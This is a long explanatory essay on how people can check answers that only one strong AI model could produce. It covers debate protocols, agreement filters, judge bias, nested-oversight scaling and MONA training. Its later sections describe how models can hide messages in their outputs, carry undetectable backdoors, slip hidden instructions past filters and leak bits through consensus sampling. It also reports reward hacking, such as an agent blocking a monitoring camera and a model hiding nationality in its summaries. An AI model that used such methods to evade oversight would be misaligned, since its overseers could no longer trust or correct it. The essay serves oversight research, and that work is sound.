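On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

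Some of the results are striking mainly because they broke a bound, even if only slightly. Big O Speedrun, a public tracker of such records, lists an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in n × (log n)^(1 − ε) steps instead of n × log n, where ε is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The tracker labels each record as claimed, verified by humans or verified in Lean.

According to Xena, about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with checkable Lean proof code. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had proof code. They make up under 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without it, but readers need time to find mistakes. A celebrated human algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before another mathematician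 found a serious error in it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

The collection can't be used to estimate how often answers that only this model produced are right, because it contains the problems on which the model made progress and gives much less information about the other nine-tenths. Willison (2026) raised the same issue about an earlier set of ten proofs. Each proof had cost OpenAI less than $2,000, but the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

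Publishing unchecked mathematics can still be reasonable, because a wrong proof does limited harm and is easy to withdraw. Suppose a wrong manuscript, mostly by wasting readers' time, does a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good. By the earlier formula, publishing without a check is worthwhile if more than about 9% of the manuscripts are correct.

### An attack that its targets accepted and an enzyme of unknown use

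HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

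The model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked with one researcher for 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. Willison quotes a prompt from the project telling the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They knew HAWK in detail and had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works. It isn't evidence about whether rival schemes that passed the same kind of review also have weaknesses.

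Two months later Anthropic announced a biological result that no expert could confirm in a day. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October the new system's function was still unknown. Similar DNA suggests what an enzyme might do, but someone has to make the enzyme and test it in a laboratory to find out.

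The discovery's novelty was also disputed. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there, which the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

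If the Copenhagen team and the agents found the same system separately, the discovery is less original but more likely to be real, because two searches led to it. If information passed from one to the other, the match adds little evidence that it is real. Determining which happened would take records of what the agents read and what people told them, because the DNA sequences are consistent with either.

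### What an agreement filter would have done

Suppose that each of these tasks had gone to the model that succeeded and to two weaker models, and that the filter released whatever most of them said. Nobody ran this experiment, but the likely results are easy to sketch:

| Output | Probable answers from the other two | Probable result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| ω is 9/4 | Unknown, but probably 2 | Abstains or releases 2 |
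| Algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths | Ordinary improvements to the cryptography | Drops the algorithm as off the subject |
| Attack on HAWK | No attack found | Reports that there is no attack |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | Other candidates, or none | Abstains |
| Circuit lower limit | Nothing, since nobody asked about circuits | Never considers it |

The vote on HAWK would do the most damage. Two reports of "no attack found" show only that two searches failed, which is no evidence against a working attack. A filter that counts them as votes would label the scheme secure. It would be better to treat a failed search as an abstention and send the one attack to the designers.

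The weaker models would probably repeat what experts expected about matrix multiplication, because they learned from the experts' writing. The same would have happened with an earlier problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, mathematicians believed for decades that no arrangement of points could do much better than a square grid. One of OpenAI's models disproved this in May 2026.

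Consensus sampling would do no better. Long texts overlap so little that it would abstain on the 111-page proof whether or not the proof was correct. It would also have blocked the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, along with nearly all the good ones.

### Whether only one system could have found them

A result can come from only one AI system because nobody has tried another on the problem. On 16 October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. ETH concerns the task of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, and under ETH no algorithm could avoid exponential growth in running time. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or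 something stronger.

Novaknown reports that the two models found algorithms with the same running time, 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed exponential. Anthropic's model used 14 million tokens with no human input. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. OpenAI's proof covers a slightly slower running time than the one in its paper, but that time still refutes the hypothesis.

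A panel containing both models would have agreed, so the answer would have passed the filter. Their agreement that the hypothesis is false would be weak evidence by itself, since a model could guess that half the time. Two identical running times are much less likely to be a coincidence. If only one of the two models had been on the panel, the same correct refutation would have been a lone answer.

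Anthropic also relied on agreement in judgement to check that its Lean proof matched its paper. It had other copies of the models that wrote the proof compare the two, and these copies could easily have shared a misreading. Outsiders later made checks that were more independent. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand, and Carlos Toledo used Claude to close a gap between the theoretical computer in the Lean proofs and an ordinary computer.

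Separate discoveries can also come from a single system. Scientific American describes researchers who separately gave the same model the same question about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states that nobody can copy, and got proofs at almost the same time. This suggests that the model's success was not a rare accident of sampling, but it doesn't show whether any other model could have done it.

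Whether an AI system finds a result first depends on its developer's budget as well as the model's ability. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, took 10,000 agents and 88 hours. eNCA (2026) reports that the computing cost millions of dollars, roughly 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results. A rival with a similar model and a smaller budget might not have found the solution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem prompted OpenAI to try. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the two companies' approaches "appear to be different".

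The most direct attempt to reproduce one of these results with other models concerns 3SUM. Before the discovery, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had each tried and failed to speed up matrix methods in a similar way, using different algebraic identities. Vassilevska Williams's student Shyan Akmal wrote up some of these attempts in 2023. After seeing the Anthropic model's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave Akmal's notes to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, together with Coppersmith's 1982 paper and a paper on related conjectures. She asked them to apply the approach in the notes to an identity in Coppersmith's paper and told them not to use the internet.

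Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. With a second prompt, each found the fast algorithm that also refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses through known conversions. When asked to draw that conclusion, both did so correctly but expressed doubt because it seemed too surprising.

Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts, and in one run Fable 5.1 concluded that the approach probably couldn't work. Three failures are limited evidence, since a model that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in 20. Even so, the results suggest that the public models could carry out the argument but had trouble finding where to start. The internal model had needed no hint. All the models were Anthropic's, so the experiment provides little evidence about other developers' models.

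The prompts also gave more help than the notes alone, because Vassilevska Williams already knew that the approach worked and which old paper contained the right identity. The original researchers had neither piece of information, and a weaker model on a panel wouldn't have them either. A filter that asked all the models the original question would have recorded one success and two failures, although the two that failed were about an hour's work from the same answer.

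An overseer could turn this into a check by giving other models the problem and part of the lone answer's method, without the conclusion, to see whether they can complete the argument themselves. Success would be better evidence than approval of a finished text, because the models would have had to work out the remaining steps. But if the hint comes from the model under suspicion, a malicious model could choose one that leads the others into the same mistake. Akmal's notes avoided that problem because a person had written them three years earlier, but few research questions come with notes like that.

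## Whether weaker overseers can judge a stronger model's answer

Many of the mathematical results from late 2026 came with Lean proofs, so nobody had to rely on a reader's opinion of them. A legal opinion, a security plan or a large program usually has no such check. Someone has to read it and judge whether it is right, and if only Model A could have written it, every available reader may be less capable than Model A. Weak readers often judge badly on their own. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b accepted most of the invalid proofs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help weak judges.

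### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two strong models argue in front of a human judge:

1. Both models see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

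In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to settle the last point in dispute, not everything about both places.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each model does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose a lie. Both debaters can be copies of the same model, so a debate about a lone answer doesn't require a second model as able as A. In the counting problem, one copy of A could defend 84 and another 72. They could divide the objects into groups and compare their counts until they reached the group with the special case, and the judge would have to count only that group.

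Irving and colleagues also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judging algorithm that runs in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP and probably many more.

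For example, suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a billion. She also has to give the count below 500 million, which implies a count for each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. After about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge has to make grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

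These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with real debates an analogy. In their one experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel's value, whereas a model debating a contract could misstate its contents unless the judge could look them up.

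### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob, the honest debater, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which, and that could take longer than anyone can wait. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

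Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
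2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim from the one Bob gave, Alice gains if she called the direction correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
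5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities in step 4.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains very little from hiding it.

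Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this game has versions of soundness and completeness, the two properties of an interactive proof. Soundness here means that, whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator with not much more computing power can keep the prover's average reward low. Completeness means that an honest prover can earn a positive average reward against any estimator, if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable.

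An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The paper measures this with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, a 10% chance of error in each can make it certain to be false, so ρ is 10. With five levels of subclaims, training needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates in the first case and 10⁵ = 100,000 in the second before it gets a useful signal.

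Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can make the overseer miss a good answer but doesn't help a dishonest prover. Long mathematical proofs tend to be unstable, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that depend on evidence and judgement. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability differently.

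The guarantee is less useful for deciding about a particular lone answer. It applies to average rewards, which should lead training towards honest answers, but the verdict in any one debate could still be wrong. The estimator in the proof also repeatedly consults the prover's own model, so Models B and C could not necessarily serve as the estimator against A. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one uses the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

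### Debate with real judges

Experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, reports that debate did not help weak AI judges significantly more than asking them the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judges lacked. It also describes an experiment in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code, and the results were mostly negative.

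Weak models may be poor stand-ins for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same, varied the judge, and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. The non-expert human judges used the debates to correct their mistakes, but the weaker models did not.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate can still help a weak AI judge assess a stronger model's answers. The judge always sees the problem and the proposed answer, and in debate it also sees a critic's stance or argument. The benefit therefore depends on what the critic can contribute. If B and C can't see why A's answer might be wrong, their criticism is unlikely to help the judge, and another copy of A may be the only useful critic.

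A reply from the model that wrote the answer can make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge did worst when it saw only the answer, better when it also saw a critique, and best when it saw the reply as well. Training with the weakened judge and all three texts reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a normal judge that saw no reply.

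The two models can also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies two advisers who try to resolve their disagreement before a judge decides. It covers judges weaker than the better adviser, including the common case of a judge weaker than both. It assumes the judge nearly always accepts an answer the advisers agree on, and otherwise nearly always picks one of their two answers. If the advisers settle on the same mistake, such a judge will almost certainly accept it.

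### How success changes with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger. They rated general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time. They had models play four games, as overseer or as opponent, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

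From these lines they estimated the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
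|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a back door that another model added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's result is less impressive than its lead over the others suggests, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate's real advantage was that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote back doors that worked. Their working back doors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

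The low figures are projections, and overseers sometimes did better in the actual games. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The researchers also told the models to deceive, used simpler back doors than real attackers would, and tested models that are now well behind the best. The estimates are therefore better evidence that the type of task matters than of how often oversight would fail today.

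It is also unclear whether judges fail because they are weaker than the model they assess. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies what happens when developers train a model to win a judge's approval. In its training runs, the judge accepted more answers over time, although no more of them were correct. The cause could be the gap in ability between the judge and the model, or it could be the judge's own ability. In the second case, a good judge might stay reliable as models improve. Separating the two explanations requires comparing different judges at similar gaps. The paper does this mostly with judges at least as large as the model they assess, so it provides little evidence about weaker overseers.

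### Judges that favour similar models

A judge can also be biased towards models that make the same mistakes as it does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree 52% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, that is 24 percentage points above 52%, out of a possible 48, so their similarity is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options.

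Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models to a large set of hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks are deserved, since accurate models agree with accurate judges, but controlling for accuracy still left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

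This bias is likely to work against lone answers. If A answers differently from the other models because it is better, judges drawn from those models may mark it down for the difference. They may also approve mistakes they would have made themselves. Goel and colleagues compared overall scores, so they did not measure the size of the effect on any single answer.

Choosing judges from different developers may help less as models become more capable. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Similar mistakes can make a panel's votes less informative. The votes of Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

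### What discussion does to a panel's disagreement

When several judges assess a lone answer, their disagreement can show where a further check would be most useful. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether each of 600 programs was correct. On the 98 programs with a 4–3 vote, the majority was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the rest. Rechecking only those 98 would cover about a sixth of the programs and find about 34 of the panel's 107 errors.

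Shu then showed each judge the other six verdicts, with short extracts of their reasoning, and asked it to decide again. Unlike the debates above, this was a discussion among the judges themselves. The comparison covers 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

| | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
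| Programs with a 4–3 vote | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

After three rounds of discussion, the panel had corrected only two of its 24 errors and was unanimous on the other 22. In the first round, 96.3% of the judges who changed their verdict moved towards the majority they had been shown. One judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its finding because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

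Most of the rise in agreement occurred without persuasion. Asking judges to reconsider, without showing them anyone else's opinion, produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the other verdicts but not the reasoning produced about 92%.

This also made an outside check less effective. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Before the discussion, the replacement corrected the verdict on two programs, though only when it replaced a judge on the mistaken side. After the discussion, it never changed a verdict, because changing one vote can change the verdict only when the judges are split 4–3.

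Before the discussion, 16 of the 24 errors came with at least one dissenting vote, but about 60% of all votes were split. Split votes were wrong about 9% of the time and unanimous ones about 7%, so a single dissent was weak evidence of an error. Close votes in the full set were much more informative. The 291 programs were also easier than average, because judges often failed to give a readable verdict on the most disputed programs. Even so, an overseer loses nothing by recording each judge's independent vote before any judge reconsiders and using it to decide what to escalate.

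### Letting a minority block an answer

Majority approval works badly when judges tend to approve everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 incorrect student programs. Most judges recognised over 96% of the good feedback but under 25% of the bad. With a majority vote, the panel caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. When any four judges could reject an output, it caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the good feedback. The panel was also used to estimate how much of each model's feedback was good, and the four-judge rule cut the largest error in those estimates from 4.8% to 2.8%.

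Most of the outputs that the minority rejected were probably good. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so at these rates about 36% of rejections would be correct. Blocking can still be the right choice, because with the harm of 1,000 and the benefit of 100 used earlier, releasing an output with a 36% chance of being bad has an expected value of 64 − 360 = −296.

Models that stood alone in He and colleagues' panels were right only about a quarter of the time, so a minority's approval is rarely enough to justify releasing an output, given those stakes. Objections from four of 14 judges can therefore be a good reason to block an answer, even though approval from only four would be a poor reason to release one.

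Passing this veto isn't enough to justify release either. The panel still accepted 69.1% of the bad feedback, whereas a useful check in the earlier 30% example could accept only about 3.1%. The researchers also needed human-marked outputs to find that four was the best number of votes. The method works best as an extra barrier, and it needs independent votes, because a discussion like the one in Shu's experiment would remove most of the dissent it relies on.

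### Rewarding only steps that the overseer can follow

Developers can also train the strong model so that it has less reason to do things its overseer can't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so a model can learn a plan that works for reasons nobody understands. Under MONA, the reward for a step has only two parts:

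reward = immediate result + overseer's approval.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later, and the overseer has to judge this before seeing how the plan turns out. A step that prepares a later trick earns no extra approval unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks in which a model could cheat over several steps:

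- **Programming:** A model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its measured score rose while its programs stayed poor. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.
- **Loan applications:** A model summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then decided using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
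- **Camera Dropbox:** An agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera that was watching and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

In both language-model tasks, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. MONA prevented the cheating without the overseer having to detect it.

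MONA also keeps the model from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took it for a mistake and later called it brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it, because no human overseer would have approved. An agreement filter at least produces a record of the answers it blocks, whereas developers who use MONA may never find out what the model could have learned.

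MONA is a poor trade where results are easy to check. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a winning move is good even if no one understands it, and a proof that Lean accepts is valid even if no one can follow it. The trade makes more sense for a business plan or a security policy, where a high score could mean either a good strategy or a successful deception. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited enough to notice and fix.

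The source of the approval also matters. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to hide nationality again, because approval now depended on results rather than on whether the step looked sensible.

Human approval of every step would be expensive, so developers would probably train another model to provide it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid world. In the original experiments, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With a learned overseer, the best agent never cheated either, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original,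 so the low figure may reflect too little training more than a flaw in the method.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test results. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A very capable model could still do a lot of damage in one step. Shorter steps make the model easier to oversee but leave more of the planning to the overseer.

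## Correct answers that may still be unsafe

A correctness check compares an output with what was requested, and many different outputs usually pass. Suppose an overseer asks Model A for a program that sorts customer records. Thousands of programs would pass every test, including some that also send the records to an outside server. A malicious model could write one of those every time, while an honest model almost never would, and their test results would look the same.

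The number of passing outputs limits how much a model can hide in its choice among them. A model that chooses among N outputs can convey log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A text with two acceptable wordings at each of 20 points has 2²⁰ versions, so the model can hide 20 bits in it. Each 20-digit card number in the image experiment by Kalai and colleagues took 67 bits, so a text with 67 such points could hold one.

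### What inspection can't find

Cryptographers have proved that a model can hide a message in ordinary-looking text or pictures without changing how often each output appears in any way that a feasible test could detect. The proofs assume that the sender and receiver share a secret key, that the output leaves enough room for choice, and that the inspector can't break standard cryptography. Under these assumptions, an overseer could compare a million suspect pictures with a million ordinary ones and find no sign of hidden messages. Paraphrasing a text destroys many hidden messages in practice, but Kalai and colleagues cite schemes that tie the message to the text's meaning, so that nobody can remove it without changing that meaning.

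A 1987 paper by Fred Cohen showed that no general method can detect every computer virus. This result concerns arbitrary programs, so an overseer can still require programs to be written in a form designed for checking.

A model can itself contain a back door. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes models that generally perform as well as the originals and misbehave only on rare inputs. Ordinary tests would miss these inputs, and the paper's cryptographic methods also hide the back door from closer inspection.

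*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves similar limits for filters placed around a model. Its main result concerns filters that read the user's prompt, and it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a long computation to open. A slow, powerful model can open such a puzzle and follow the instructions inside, while a much faster filter can't tell that the prompt contains hidden instructions.

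Their result on output filters holds even if the filter is no weaker than the model. They show that for every model there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This assumes the filter has no direct access to the measure of harm. If harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build, so the result matters only for outputs whose consequences are hard to predict.

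These proofs show that such models can exist, but not how common they are. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct behave in contrived ways.

An overseer may be able to remove a harm without finding it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof that, for some tasks, detecting a bad output is strictly harder than producing a corrected one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove back doors that nobody has detected. Its methods depend on the structure of the function the model is supposed to compute. If the function has no structure and the defender can only query the model, removing the back door takes as much work as relearning the task from examples.

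### A limit on what an unsafe model can convey

Consensus sampling, which releases an output only if enough models could have written it, avoids inspection altogether. Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can use it to convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, where R is the maximum number of attempts. They show that the algorithm gives exactly the same results as this procedure:

1. Draw R outputs using only the safe models.
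2. Choose a whole number t from 1 to R + 1.
3. Release output number t, or abstain if t is R + 1.

The unsafe models affect only the choice of t, which has 11 possible values when R = 10 and so can carry about 3.5 bits. If the safe models would produce a particular 20-digit card number only by luck, the chance that a response contains that number is at most about one in 10¹⁹.

The limit assumes that each model's reported probabilities describe how it produces outputs. An operator that runs the models can ensure this by making the random draws itself. If another company runs Model A, it could report ordinary probabilities while picking outputs that carry a message.

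Repeated use weakens the protection because the bits add up. At 3.5 bits per response, an unsafe model might convey a whole card number in 20 responses. Retrying after an abstention also weakens the protection, since up to ten runs of ten rounds each amount to one run with R = 100. That raises the limit to 6.7 bits per response and makes the bound on harmful outputs ten times looser. The looser version of the algorithm, which multiplies every chance of release by 2^L, adds L bits to the limit. With L = 17 and R = 10, four responses could be enough to convey the card number.

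*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes that if someone judges a response unsafe, the operator should find the model that gave it the highest probability and stop using that model on similar tasks. This could cut off a model that causes visible harm, but a well-hidden message would never trigger the rule.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of the damage, since a single bit is enough to send a signal that two parties agreed on beforehand.

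### Having a small model write the answer

None of this helps with an answer that only Model A can write, because the algorithm would almost always abstain. In an appendix, Kalai and colleagues suggest building the output around a small model that they believe is too weak to hide harmful content well. They don't test the idea, but they outline several versions:

- **Hints:** Large models write short hints, and the small model writes the answer.
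- **Gatekeepers:** The large models also judge whether the small model's answer is valid.
- **A set of valid answers:** The operator draws from the small model's outputs but keeps only those in a set V, such as the valid proofs of a theorem.
- **Training:** Developers train large models to give valid answers while staying close to what the small model would write.

Hints alone don't solve the problem of an answer that only one model can produce. Suppose three copies of the small model receive hints from A, B and C respectively, and only A's hint leads to a proof. The other two copies will almost never write that proof, so consensus sampling with two models assumed safe still blocks it. If all three copies receive A's hint, they may agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that the hint is harmless.

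A malicious gatekeeper can reject good answers until it sees one that suits its purposes. If it reads up to 1,000 drafts and approves one or none, its choice can convey about 10 bits. A proof checker such as Lean can't select answers this way. If Lean tests each draft and the operator releases the first that passes, Model A can convey only the information in its hint.

A small trusted model may be able to screen prose proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models judged proofs with a balanced accuracy within about 10% of the best models', although their judgments were less consistent. With a set of prompts aimed at its typical mistakes, Qwen3.5-35B did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study measured how well models find errors in proofs, which is a different skill from finding hidden messages.

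Drawing from a set of valid answers can take a lot of computation. If the small model writes a valid proof once in a million attempts, the operator needs a million attempts on average. Keeping only valid proofs also makes each one, including any harmful ones, up to a million times more likely. Making valid proofs more common, for instance with a good hint, reduces both problems.

### Can a small model write a proof from a hint?

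Wischermann, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *ProofCompass*, tested this to save computation, with no safety aim. A general model from Google's Gemini family guided DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5-RL, a small model that writes Lean proofs:

1. Gemini writes a proof in prose and summarises it, and the small model makes 16 attempts using the summary.
2. If they all fail, Gemini looks through the intermediate claims (lemmas) in those attempts and selects up to five.
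3. The small model tries to prove the theorem assuming these lemmas, and then tries to prove the lemmas.
4. Lean checks the assembled proof.

These are the results on miniF2F, a set of competition and undergraduate problems:

| Help from Gemini | Attempts by the small model | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 51.6% |
| Prose only | 128 | 52.9% |
| Choice of lemmas only | 128 | 53.3% |
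| Both | 128 | 55.3% |
| None | 3,200 | 54.9% |

Alone, the small model needed 25 times as many attempts to do as well as it did with both kinds of help. The gain at 128 attempts was only about nine theorems out of 244, so the differences between kinds of help could be luck. The row with only a choice of lemmas is the most interesting for safety, because the small model improved without reading anything Gemini had written. Gemini only chose among claims the small model had already made.

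Hints help some provers and hurt others. In *MathAdv* (2026), hints in ordinary language helped two general models write Lean proofs but made two specialised provers much worse. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) gave small provers a short outline of a proof's structure. With outlines, one prover proved 55 theorems instead of 38. Another proved only one more in total, but it proved three that no model in the study had proved without an outline.

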